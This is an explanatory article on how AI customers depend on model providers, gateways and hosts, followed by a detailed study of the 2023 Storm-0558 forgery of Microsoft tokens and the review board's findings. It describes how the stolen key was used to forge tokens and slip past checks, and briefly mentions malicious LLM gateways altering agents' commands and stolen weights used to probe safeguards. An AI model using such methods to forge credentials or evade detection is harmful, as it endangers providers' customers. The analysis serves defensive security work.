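# The AI provider as a single point of failure: what the Storm-0558 breach of Microsoft shows about AI security frameworks

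## How customers depend on an AI provider

Most companies that use a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, send their text over the internet to a model provider, a company that runs the model and sends back its answer. Some providers are also developers, meaning they trained the models they offer, while others only host models that someone else trained. The customer may be a bank with an internal chatbot or a software firm that builds the model into a product. The software firm's users then depend on the provider too, often without knowing its name.

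A customer who rents access to an AI model doesn't need to buy the machines or hire the specialists to run it, but relies for part of its security on a provider whose systems it can hardly inspect. Businesses accepted the same trade-off when they moved their email to the cloud. The danger became clear in 2023, when intruders used one signing key stolen from Microsoft to read the email of senior government officials. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, cites that incident as one of the reasons for new guidance. How similar the risk is for AI customers depends on who handles their data on its way to and from the model.

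### The path of one request

An insurer's claims staff might use an in-house assistant that runs on Claude, Anthropic's model family. The insurer buys access through Foundry, the AI service of Microsoft's Azure cloud. When a claims handler asks for a summary of a medical report, the insurer's own application first assembles the prompt from the question, the report and standing instructions on how the model should behave. Later, it decides what to do with the answer. The application can therefore read and change everything sent to the model and everything the model returns.

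The application then has to prove who is making the request, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two ways to do so. One is an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who has the key can use the account, usually until somebody replaces it. The other is an access token, a signed credential that shows who is making the request and what they may do. Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, issues these tokens. They typically expire after an hour, so a stolen token is far less useful than a stolen API key.

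But a token is only as trustworthy as its signature. Microsoft says its identity platform signs each token with the private half of a signing key and publishes the other half. Any application that receives a token uses the published half to check that the signature is genuine.

Many customers put a gateway, also called a router, between their application and the provider. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual motives: managing keys in one place, lowering cost, and switching models when one fails. A gateway checks the caller's credential, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider and so holds the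 whole exchange in plain text. The gateway can read the medical report and alter the summary, and the application cannot tell from outside whether it received the model's real answer.

Alteration does the most harm when the model works as an agent, meaning that software carries out the commands in its answers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious gateways in use that could tamper with such commands or steal secrets. A customer that runs its own gateway avoids the untrusted operator but still depends on whoever wrote the software. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) gives the example of LiteLLM, a gateway package into which attackers inserted malicious code.

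After the gateway, the request goes to the model host, the company whose machines store or run the model. The model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. The host runs the model on the request to produce an answer, a step called inference. Ordinary inference requires the prompt in readable form, so the host can read both the question and the answer. The host can also change the answer by swapping the model, editing the instructions sent with the prompt, or filtering the output.

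It can be hard to tell from a product's name which company hosts it. The insurer in the example pays through its Azure bill, but Anthropic operates the service under both hosting options, one on Azure's infrastructure and one on Anthropic's own. Each response includes two tracking numbers, and Anthropic asks customers to give both when they contact support, because an investigation may have to follow the request through both companies' systems. Under the Azure option, prompts and answers that Anthropic's safety systems flag for review stay in storage on Azure, while safety scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. Some customers object to such arrangements. In a report on Anthropic's role as data processor and the lack of a European processing zone, InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry.

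Amazon's cloud company, AWS, divides the work differently in Bedrock, its service for renting models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS receives the model developer's software and copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team controls. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it sees no logs, prompts or answers. Microsoft similarly promises not to give OpenAI access to prompts sent to the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Anthropic may therefore handle a Claude customer's text on one cloud, while AWS handles it on another.

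A cloud provider owns the physical machines that the host's software runs on. In Bedrock, the host and the cloud provider are the same company. If a host rents its machines, the cloud provider's administrators control the layer beneath all the host's software, and so does anyone who breaks into that layer. The operating system and the software that divides a machine among several tenants can ordinarily read the memory of whatever runs above them. Special hardware can prevent this, but only if the host has built its service to use it.

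A model's developer may play no part in handling customers' requests, as on Bedrock. It still affects customers because it produced the weights, and a flaw or hidden behaviour in them would be present on every host that copies them. Developers also set conditions for access to their models, and these conditions affect who may read a prompt.

AWS's terms changed several times in 2026 for that reason. In April AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still described the checks for misuse as fully automated, with no human access to what customers sent or received. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required 30 days' retention and human review, and AWS told customers that they had to opt into sharing data with Anthropic before they could use the model. By October, AWS's *Data retention* had made that option obsolete, because AWS would do the reviewing itself and pass nothing to Anthropic.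 Customers can still choose to have nothing stored when they use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Each of these arrangements may be reasonable, but customers learned of them from the provider's own descriptions, and a security review done in April would have been wrong by the summer for anyone who adopted the new model.

The answer to the claims handler travels back through the same parties. A few companies learn something about the customer without handling the request. OpenAI used an analytics firm, Mixpanel, on its developer platform. When an attacker broke into Mixpanel in November 2025, names, email addresses and rough locations of OpenAI's API customers leaked, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

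### Five things a provider can lose

If a customer leaks its own API key, the damage is limited. Someone runs up its bill and perhaps reads its stored data. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an attacker can reach with one stolen secret or compromised system. Five kinds of asset at a provider have a blast radius that covers many customers. Their loss can harm secrecy (someone reads what they should not), correctness (someone changes what the customer receives) or availability (the service stops).

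**Identity keys.** Anyone who copies a signing key can create tokens for any user the key covers, and services will accept them. Galluzzo and Regenscheid compare this to handing over the "keys to the kingdom". Usually, the service that receives a token checks the signature itself and does not ask the issuer whether it issued the token, so a forgery may leave no trace at the issuer. Galluzzo told Fierce Network that a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with (*Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*).

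The theft of a signing key first harms the secrecy of customers' data, and also its correctness where forged tokens permit changes. The repair can also disrupt availability, because Microsoft reserves the right to replace its signing keys immediately in an emergency, and an application that can't switch to the new keys in time will reject valid tokens.

**Staff credentials that open customer data.** Providers let some employees read customer text, for instance to investigate abuse. Microsoft's reviewers may read only samples that its monitoring has flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval, a specially secured workstation and the number of the individual request. Such rules limit the damage a stolen login can do but don't eliminate it, and customers must trust that every other internal login is as restricted. A stolen login mainly threatens secrecy,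 but it also threatens correctness if the account has editing rights. Gil reported in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* that hackers used stolen internal credentials at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts openly available models, to get into Uber's account.

Customers leave passwords and keys with an AI provider so that a hosted model can fetch files or write to a database. A thief who takes them can enter systems that the provider does not run and cannot monitor. The theft itself breaches confidentiality, and any further damage depends on what each key gives access to. The intruders at Fireworks reached customers' environment variables, the settings in which programmers often keep such keys, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that the attack on Cursor, a maker of coding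 software, began with an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks.

**Write access to the models or their instructions** mainly threatens the correctness of answers. A person who can edit the instructions that a provider adds to every prompt, or replace the weights that its machines load, changes the answers for every customer who uses that model. The service keeps running, so the usual alarms don't go off. Customers might notice odd answers, but language models also give those without any tampering. Research on the request path offers little help. Xie and colleagues designed a gateway whose operator can neither read nor alter the traffic, but they assume that the provider and the model are honest.

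Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the provider. This first harms the developer, whose most expensive product is no longer secret. Customers may notice nothing, since the original keeps running. They have more at stake if they have fine-tuned a model on their own data, because the resulting weights are theirs and may carry traces of that data. The thief can also experiment in private with ways around the model's safeguards and then try them on the copy that everyone else still uses, so the theft can also threaten the correctness of that copy's output. Deleting the weights would disrupt the service until the provider restored a backup.

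### Three ways of being a single point of failure

A component is a single point of failure if its failure alone brings down the whole system. The term comes from reliability engineering, where the concern is outages, but it also applies to secrecy and correctness. A customer can secure its own network perfectly and still have its data stolen because another company lost a key.

An AI provider can become a single point of failure through **provider compromise**, in which an attacker gains control over some of the provider's own systems, secrets or staff accounts. An attack on one customer is not provider compromise, even if it looks the same to the attacker. In LLMjacking, for example, criminals use or resell someone else's paid access to AI models. They can reach only one account with a key stolen from a single customer, but can choose among many customers' accounts if they steal credentials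 from the provider.

**Insider misuse** occurs when someone misuses their legitimate access, so it requires no break-in. An outsider using an employee's stolen password is not an insider. Stronger login checks stop such outsiders but not the real employee, so a provider also needs other measures, such as a second person's approval for sensitive changes and logs that the employee cannot edit.

**Concentration** means that many customers depend on the same few providers, so one failure can reach them all even if nobody has done anything wrong. Fireworks alone has more than 10,000 customers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). Products from two unrelated vendors may run on the same host without their buyers knowing it, so a single event can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.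 The event may also be a decision, such as the US export-control directive that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals in June 2026, as Virtualization Review (2026) reported from Anthropic's statement. Concentration also makes the other two dangers worse, since a stolen key or a disloyal employee does more damage at a company that serves thousands of others.

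Adding a second provider, with a gateway to switch between the two, protects a customer against an outage. It also adds two systems, possibly run by two different companies, that can read the customer's prompts, and all the traffic passes through the gateway. *Rewriting the Response Path* notes that recent studies describe such relays as concentrated risk nodes. A web shop that mainly fears downtime could reasonably add a second provider, while a hospital that mainly fears disclosure could reasonably stay with one.

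To choose well, either of them would need to know how the provider might fail, and much of the available advice comes from the sellers. A vendor framework is a published guide to AI security risks and controls, written by a company that sells AI or cloud services or by a coalition of such companies. Cloud vendors commonly divide security into the vendor's duties and the customer's, so their advice concentrates on the customer's half. In its data protection guidance, for instance, AWS recommends strong logins, encrypted connections and activity logs for the customer's own account. These measures are sound, but they would not protect a signing key inside the provider. In the example division of duties that Galluzzo and Regenscheid give, only the provider issues and signs tokens. They also concede that government agencies cannot always see enough of outside services to spot and respond to a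 threat. If a federal agency cannot, an insurer probably cannot either. Do the vendors' guides tell a customer how the vendor itself might fail?

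## How one stolen Microsoft key opened government email

The 2023 breach of Microsoft is a provider failure known in enough detail to test such guides against. In May and June of that year, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged access tokens and used them to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The attack did not depend on any mistake by those customers, because the key used to forge the tokens was Microsoft's.

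The US government referred the case to the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a panel of officials and private-sector security specialists. The main public account is the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which draws on information from 20 organisations, including Microsoft. According to the board, Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000 and has ties to the Chinese government. Security companies link it to a 2009 campaign against Google and other firms, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose login devices tens of millions of people used. If those links are right, the group had been attacking login systems for more than a decade before it obtained Microsoft's key.

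### From a consumer key to a government mailbox

Microsoft runs two identity systems. One serves consumers, such as people with a personal Hotmail address. The other, then called Azure Active Directory and now Entra ID, serves the staff of companies and public bodies. Each system has its own signing keys, and a key from one should not work in the other. Storm-0558 had a copy of a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

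*Compromised Microsoft Key*, by researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, describes the forgery. The attacker writes a token that names the victim, for instance by email address, and signs it with the stolen key. The attacker does this on their own computer, without the victim's password or device, so Microsoft's identity system has no record of it.

The 2016 key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces its wider reach to a change the company made in September 2018. Customers wanted to build applications that accepted both consumer and work accounts, so Microsoft began to list the public halves of both systems' keys at one shared web address, or endpoint. Any application that used the shared list then had to check both that the signature was genuine and that the key used to create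 it was valid for that type of account.

Microsoft explained the second check in its documentation, but the software library it gave developers for verifying tokens checked only the signature. Developers had to add the second check themselves. When Microsoft's own mail systems switched to the shared endpoint in 2022, their developers assumed that the library performed both checks and did not add the missing one. From then on, a token signed with a consumer key could open a work mailbox.

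Nobody outside the group knows how it found this out. Microsoft told the board that the group might have used trial and error, since it had been experimenting in test accounts on Microsoft's cloud. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* suggests that the group could instead have read the library's public code, seen that the second check was missing, and correctly guessed that some developers would forget to add it. Wiz adds that if Microsoft's own staff misunderstood the documentation, its customers' developers may have too.

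A second flaw made the access easier to keep. According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the intruders used a forged token to enter Outlook on the web, then requested another from one of its interfaces for Exchange Online, the mail service behind it. The interface wrongly let them exchange tokens it had issued earlier for new ones. The group's scripts then downloaded messages, attachments and lists of folders. The scripts could send requests through proxy servers, which hid where the traffic came from. The board adds that some of the group's servers were near its targets, probably to make the traffic look ordinary.

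The board found that Storm-0558 could use the key and the missing check to fully open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The key's blast radius was essentially the mail service's entire customer base.

### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Providers limit the damage from a stolen signing key by rotating their keys, or replacing them on a schedule and no longer accepting the old ones. Wiz recommends doing this every few weeks. The certificate for the stolen key was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, and Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its services still accepted the key more than two years later.

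According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago without automatic key rotation, so staff changed the keys by hand, and infrequently. Microsoft had automated rotation for its enterprise system and intended to do the same for the consumer system, but had not yet done so. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to a manual rotation, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. Unexpected difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems also delayed the removal of the 2016 key. Microsoft had no automated system to alert the responsible teams to the age of their active keys.

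Stopping the rotation probably looked cautious at the time, because a badly handled key change locks customers out within minutes, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. To keep its service available, Microsoft let the secrecy of its customers' data depend on nobody ever having copied a five-year-old key. A pause of a few weeks would have added little risk, but this one had no end date, and Microsoft had no alarm to show that it was still in force.

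Microsoft has called the stolen key "inactive", but its services still trusted any token signed with it. The key was inactive only in the sense that Microsoft's own systems no longer used it to sign tokens. Wiz checked archived copies of Microsoft's published key lists and found that the key was listed from at least 2016 until some point between 27 June and 5 July 2023. The certificate's expiry date evidently made no difference to the services that relied on the list.

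### What the intruders read, and for how long

Microsoft (2023) dated the first known access to 15 May 2023 and initially put the number of affected organisations at about 25. The board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft took that date from logs it normally kept for only 30 days.

By the final count, Storm-0558 had broken into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, then US ambassador to China; Daniel Kritenbrink, the senior State Department official for East Asia; and Congressman Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. The group also got into accounts at three think tanks, four foreign government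 bodies, four educational institutions and three private companies outside the US. Several of the State Department employees whose mail it read were preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's upcoming trip to Beijing.

Storm-0558 broke into only twenty-two organizations, though its stolen key could open nearly every mailbox on the service. Microsoft believes that the intruders limited their targets because each additional one raised the risk of discovery. The low count therefore reflects what the group wanted and is little evidence that Microsoft had protected its other customers well. A less patient criminal group with the same key might have taken far more, though it would probably have been caught sooner.

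The date on which Microsoft shut the intruders out is less clear. The board writes that Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, but that it discovered on 26 June that this key had signed the tokens. Microsoft's technical analysis (2023) gives a different sequence. On 26 June the company stopped the abuse of token renewal, and on 27 June it blocked tokens signed with the stolen key from Outlook on the web. It finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the stolen key's use for the affected consumer accounts on 3 July.

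The later dates are more plausible. The board cites that same analysis for 24 June, along with an anonymous source, but the archived lists that Wiz examined still contained the key on 27 June. Six weeks from 15 May also ends on 26 June. Microsoft may have taken a first step on the 24th that its account omits. The difference matters mainly to customers working out how long their mailboxes were exposed, for whom the longer period is the safer assumption. In both accounts, the block worked. The board reports that Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost immediately to get back into the same mailboxes, which it probably would not have needed to do if the key still worked.

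### The alert that caught it

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected the breach after Microsoft had missed both the theft of its key and the forged tokens. On 15 June 2023 the department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail, and the next day an in-house alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert used a log named MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox.

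According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, State's analysts had spent three years studying unusual access to mailboxes. They listed the applications that normally touched the department's mail and wrote the rules behind the alert, which raised an alarm when an unfamiliar application appeared or a familiar one behaved differently. A forged token gets past the login check because it looks valid, but opening the mail still leaves a trace in the log. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, credits the discovery to this log and to the department's record of normal activity. CISA had no key to forge tokens, so it later imitated the attack with genuine ones and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

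Even so, the analysts could easily have missed the breach. Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, the new alerts could have passed for normal activity, and the analysts rated them only moderately serious. They investigated anyway and called Microsoft on Friday 16 June, at the start of a holiday weekend. By Monday they had established that someone had read six State Department accounts. They later found seven more, one only by analysing a rented server the attackers had used.

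The department had the log because it paid for G5, Microsoft's premium licence for government agencies. Cheaper licences did not include the log, and the board found that few, if any, of the other victims had paid for it. The log is also so large that few organisations studied it closely, and a small one would struggle to. A local authority with two IT staff could have bought G5 and still missed the intrusion.

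Microsoft says its investigators first assumed, wrongly, that Storm-0558 was stealing properly issued tokens, most likely with malware on the customer's devices. Under that theory, the breach would have been the customer's problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed early advice based on the same theory and needlessly spent two days collecting victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads. Microsoft's analysts then noticed that the login data inside Exchange Online did not match any token in the identity system's logs. They next suspected a stolen enterprise key, and recognised the signature of the old consumer key only after further analysis.

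This slow start matters to any customer that shares responsibility for security with its provider. For ten days, the working theory was that the fault was on the customers' side, and the customers could not disprove it. Only Microsoft had the evidence that settled the question, a comparison of the tokens in use with the tokens issued.

Once investigators knew which key to look for, they could reliably identify the group's tokens, because no Microsoft system used that key to sign tokens for work accounts. Microsoft searched its records for the signature and obtained the malware the group used to make its tokens. It also watched the group try to use the key after the key had stopped working. On that basis, the company believes it has identified every individual the group targeted.

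### Why victims could not count their losses

The victims had much less evidence. After the discovery, Microsoft switched on the premium logging for the organisations it had identified, but that recorded only later activity. For most of them, nobody had collected the log during the intrusion, so there was none to hand over.

According to the board, Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that Storm-0558 had taken data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on 6 June. Commerce learned that some of Microsoft's information came from internal logs used to track attackers, and asked to see them so that it could assess the damage itself and check its bureaus. It received parts of its own audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Record reported that the board criticised Microsoft for not providing the logs Commerce had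 requested. The British victims had no premium logging either. The National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity, and the number of emails stolen in Britain remains unknown.

These organisations therefore had to rely on Microsoft's account of what the thief had done with its key. That account may well have been right in every case. But a department would struggle to work out which negotiating papers a foreign government had read when it had no list of messages and the start date had moved by two weeks.

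Efforts to warn individual victims also went badly. Only Microsoft could identify most of them, and the law and its contracts limited what it could tell the authorities without the victims' consent. It sent notices by email, text message and a pop-up in its login app, but some recipients mistook them for spam. Congressman Bacon received an email asking him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. The new password would not have kept Storm-0558 out, because the group did not need his password to get in. A month later, the FBI told him what had happened and assured him that he had done nothing wrong.

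### How the key was stolen

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer able to break its encryption and an insider who copied the key when the company made it. It assigned each hypothesis to a team, which had to prove how the theft happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it was still investigating.

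Microsoft's preferred explanation starts with an earlier break-in. In April 2020, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, which made software for 5G phone networks. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer whose expertise interested the group. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the compromised device joined its network. The intruders captured one of the engineer's access tokens and reused it to log in as the engineer. They had access between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems and the management of Microsoft's cloud.

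In September 2023 Microsoft described how the engineer's account might have led to the key. A computer in the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. Crash dumps should not contain keys, but Microsoft wrote that a software fault had let the key into this one. Staff then moved the file from the isolated signing environment to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network, which the engineer's account could reach. In March 2024 Microsoft publicly acknowledged that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still thinks the most likely explanation is that the key left the signing environment through operational errors and the group took it through the engineer's account.

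The evidence for this explanation is thin. Microsoft links the two intrusions mainly because the 2021 one is the only other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network that it knows of. The timing and the group's interest in identity systems are consistent with the explanation, but no log shows the key leaving the signing system or the group copying it, and Microsoft did not keep the records that might have settled the question. Other explanations are also plausible and would call for different repairs.

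The missing records also make it harder to rule out an insider. Microsoft's investigation found no evidence that an insider took part in the 2023 intrusion, and the company thinks it unlikely. The engineer from Affirmed Networks was a victim whose access someone else misused, so the 2021 break-in is a case of provider compromise. But investigators found no trace of anyone stealing the key, and an employee who copied it years ago might have left none either. An outside attack is still the better guess, because Storm-0558 has a long history of breaking into login systems.

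How long the group held the key is also uncertain. Wiz points out that if the crash dump and the theft both date from soon after April 2021, Storm-0558 could have had the key for two years before anyone noticed. It could have used the key on consumer accounts throughout that time, but not on work mailboxes until 2022, when Microsoft's mail systems began to accept consumer signatures for them. The board also considers it unresolved whether the group took other keys at the same time.

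### How far the key reached

Microsoft's first statements concerned only Exchange Online and Outlook.com, its mail services for organisations and consumers. On 21 July 2023 Wiz argued that the same key could have opened a great many other applications. Its researchers had matched the fingerprint that Microsoft published for the stolen key with an entry in the public key lists, and then worked out which kinds of application relied on those lists. Their analysis covered applications that used version 2.0 of Microsoft's login protocol:

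| Accounts the application accepts | Exposure to forged tokens, according to Wiz |
|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Any user's account |
| Personal and work accounts | Any personal account, and work accounts too if the application did not check which system had issued the token |
| Work accounts from any organisation | Exposed only if the application was wrongly set up to use the shared key list |
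| Work accounts from one organisation | Not exposed |

Wiz listed Microsoft's SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams among the affected products, along with other companies' applications that offer a "Login with Microsoft" button. It also warned that replacing the key might not end an intruder's access. An intruder who had already entered an application could have created new credentials there, and an application that kept an old copy of the key list might still accept the stolen key.

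Microsoft publicly rejected the argument. A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that many of Wiz's claims were "speculative and not evidence based". In a statement quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*, the company said it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft denies Chinese hackers could have cracked its cloud services too*, Microsoft also said it had no evidence that the technique was used on further accounts after it invalidated the key, and that Storm-0558 had since changed its methods. Yet Wiz had thanked Microsoft's team, in the post that made the claims, for helping to check its technical accuracy.

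Most of this reply concerns what the group did, but Wiz had described what the key made possible, and the evidence supports Wiz on that. Microsoft confirmed in September that its library had lacked the check Wiz identified, and the Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that the intruders could have used the key on other Microsoft applications. The board said the same of other companies' applications that trusted the key, either because they served consumers or because their developers had also left out the check. It did not find that any such access took place, and it recorded Microsoft's confidence, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that only Exchange Online was affected.

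That confidence deserves some weight for Microsoft's own services, though Wiz asked whether the company's logs go back far enough and hold enough detail to support it. It deserves less for applications run by other companies, because those applications check tokens themselves. The best evidence of a forgery would be in those companies' records, but according to Wiz, most of them do not log which key signed a token. A company that offered "Login with Microsoft" in those years may be unable to tell whether Storm-0558 used a forged token to get in.

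## What the review board concluded about Microsoft

Although Microsoft could not say how it had lost the key, the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in March 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board also found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It meant that Microsoft had repeatedly put other goals ahead of security investment and risk management.

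The board gave seven reasons for its conclusion. Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed. It had not noticed the loss of its key and learned of the intrusion from a customer. It lacked security controls that other large cloud providers had. In 2021 it had let an acquired company's employee connect a compromised laptop to its network. It had left inaccurate public statements about the breach uncorrected for months. A second state-backed group had also broken into Microsoft, which the company disclosed in January 2024. Finally, so many essential services run on Microsoft's products that the board expected the highest level of security, accountability and transparency from the company.

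The board criticizes Microsoft for the number of failings and for how easily it could have avoided some of them. It concedes that any one failing "might be understandable".

### Which control would have stopped the breach

According to the board, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys by hand, finished automating the job, or set up alerts for old keys.

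The case for rotation is persuasive, although a new key doesn't shut out a thief who can come back and copy it. If Storm-0558 still had access, rotation might only have made the group return for the new key. Monthly replacement, which the board suggests, would have forced it to return repeatedly, giving Microsoft another chance to notice each time. The case for alerts is weaker. Microsoft had chosen to stop rotating keys and had put off retiring this one, so an alert would have helped only if it reached someone willing to overrule those decisions.

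Keeping consumer and work keys apart would have limited the breach but not prevented it. If Exchange Online had rejected consumer signatures for work accounts, Storm-0558 could not have read the State Department's mail or any other organisation's. The group could still have opened personal mailboxes, including the Hotmail accounts of some government employees.

Microsoft could also have looked for tokens it had not issued. Some providers put proprietary data into every token they create, and a forger who doesn't know about the data will leave it out. The board thinks a check for tokens missing this data would probably have let Microsoft stop or detect the intrusion on its own, though it admits that a skilled attacker might find and copy the data.

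Stateful validation is stricter because the provider records each token in a database when it issues it, and rejects any token that the database does not contain. Someone who steals the signing key then can't forge a token that the provider will accept without also getting access to the database. This works however the key was stolen, so it seems the best defence against a theft that nobody has explained. But it protects only the provider's own services, because other companies' applications that accept a Microsoft login can't use it.

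### The explanation that stood for six months

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation. It called theft from a crash dump only "the most probable mechanism" by which the attacker got the key, but it stated as fact that the dump had contained the key and said it had corrected three faults along that route.

Readers could easily think the case was solved. TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported that the key had been "accidentally lurking" in the debugging environment, and later added a note about the correction.

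Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised it had no evidence of a dump containing the key. It told the board this in November 2023 and said it was considering an update. When the board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice, and that it would reassess the post once the investigation was complete. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update "in the near future", and published one a week later.

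In the same correction, Microsoft revised two other statements about the crash dump. It had blamed a software fault for the key's presence in the file, but now wrote that the fault affected only whether the file could leave the secure signing environment. It had also described moving such files out as standard practice, but now said it had meant only that its rules did not forbid this at the time.

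Microsoft had told the board early in the review that the errors were "not material", probably reasoning that they changed nothing for customers in practice. In November it assured the board that the number of victims and the depth and timing of the intrusion were the same as before, and in its correction it told customers that they didn't need to take any further action.

The board disagreed, and its argument was stronger. A company that knows how an intruder got in can close that route and check that it stays closed. Otherwise, the route may still be open. A bank deciding in October 2023 whether to keep its email with Microsoft would have read that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause, when Microsoft already knew it could not support that claim. The bank might well have stayed anyway, but it would have decided based on false information.

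The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), read the review as accusing Microsoft of "a lack of sincerity". The board itself used milder language, calling the September statement mistaken and objecting that Microsoft knowingly left it uncorrected.

### How other providers protect their keys

The board also asked other large cloud companies how they guard against the theft of a signing key. After the 2009 attacks that investigators have linked to Storm-0558, Google rebuilt its identity system to use stateful tokens, which it can check against a database, wherever possible. It also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the life of stateless tokens, which it cannot check this way.

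AWS avoids such tokens in its main system for signing requests. Each user or role at a customer has its own secret, and software derives a narrower key from it to sign each request. The signature authorises only that action, so an eavesdropper who copies it gains very little. Oracle requires each customer to sign every request with its own pair of keys. A thief who stole one customer's key at AWS or Oracle could not use it to gain access to other customers.

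From these interviews the board compiled eight practices. Besides rotation, stateful tokens, separate keys for each customer and hidden data in tokens, it recommends that providers:

- tie each token to one session or request, so that a copy is useless elsewhere
- use the same software library to check tokens in all their services
- store keys in isolated systems, if possible in dedicated hardware
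- mark all the tokens that stem from one login, so that customers can trace them in their logs

According to the board, each of the eight practices is in use at one or more major providers. This shows that all of them are feasible, though no single provider necessarily uses all eight. The board's footnotes cite meetings with the companies, so the comparison rests largely on what Microsoft's competitors said about their own security.

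### What the board asked of every provider

Only the first two of the board's 25 recommendations concern Microsoft alone. In those two, the board asked the chief executive and directors to publish a plan with dates for security reforms and hold managers to it, and to consider prioritizing security over new features until the company had made substantial security improvements. Most of the others address cloud providers in general or the US government.

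Several of the board's recommendations deal with logs. The board wants providers to record every access to the systems that hold their most powerful keys, and to keep those records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It suggests ten years for some especially valuable logs. It also wants customers to receive logs of all access to their business data, at no extra charge and for at least six months by default. These logs should include access by the provider, so that customers could see when its staff, or someone using a stolen staff account, had opened their files. If this had been the rule in 2023, the Commerce Department could have investigated without asking Microsoft for its records.

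On disclosure, the board asks providers to say what they do not know as well as what they do, and to correct significant errors promptly. It also asks them to tell the US government about any intrusion they suspect a foreign state carried out, even where no law requires it, and to add every flaw they find to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Cloud companies often leave out flaws they can repair without the customer's help, which deprives customers of a way to judge how often their provider makes dangerous mistakes.

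The board proposes warning victims with an alert that comes from the phone's operating system and looks nothing like the emails that recipients mistook for spam. Providers should also check that victims of serious intrusions have received the warning, tell them how to protect themselves, and put them in touch with the authorities.

The board also criticised the US government's own security requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. These requirements did not consistently demand sound handling of keys and tokens, so a provider could meet them and still have the weaknesses that Storm-0558 exploited. The board recommended stricter logging rules, more frequent checks of widely used services, and special reviews after very serious incidents.

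### Whether the breach shows a bad culture

A decision that led to a disaster is easy to call reckless in hindsight. Microsoft's pause in key rotation, for example, probably looked cautious at the time. Investigators who spend seven months on the causes of a breach will also find avoidable errors at almost any company, and nobody searched Google's or Amazon's systems in the same way.

Microsoft's competitors had redesigned their identity systems well before 2023, which partly answers this objection because it shows that the danger was foreseeable. Microsoft had the same warnings from the attacks of 2009 and 2011, and it had years to finish automating its key rotation. Its pricing also gave it a reason to keep useful logs out of cheaper licences. A commentary in SecurityWeek objected that the company was using its own security problems to sell customers more expensive packages.

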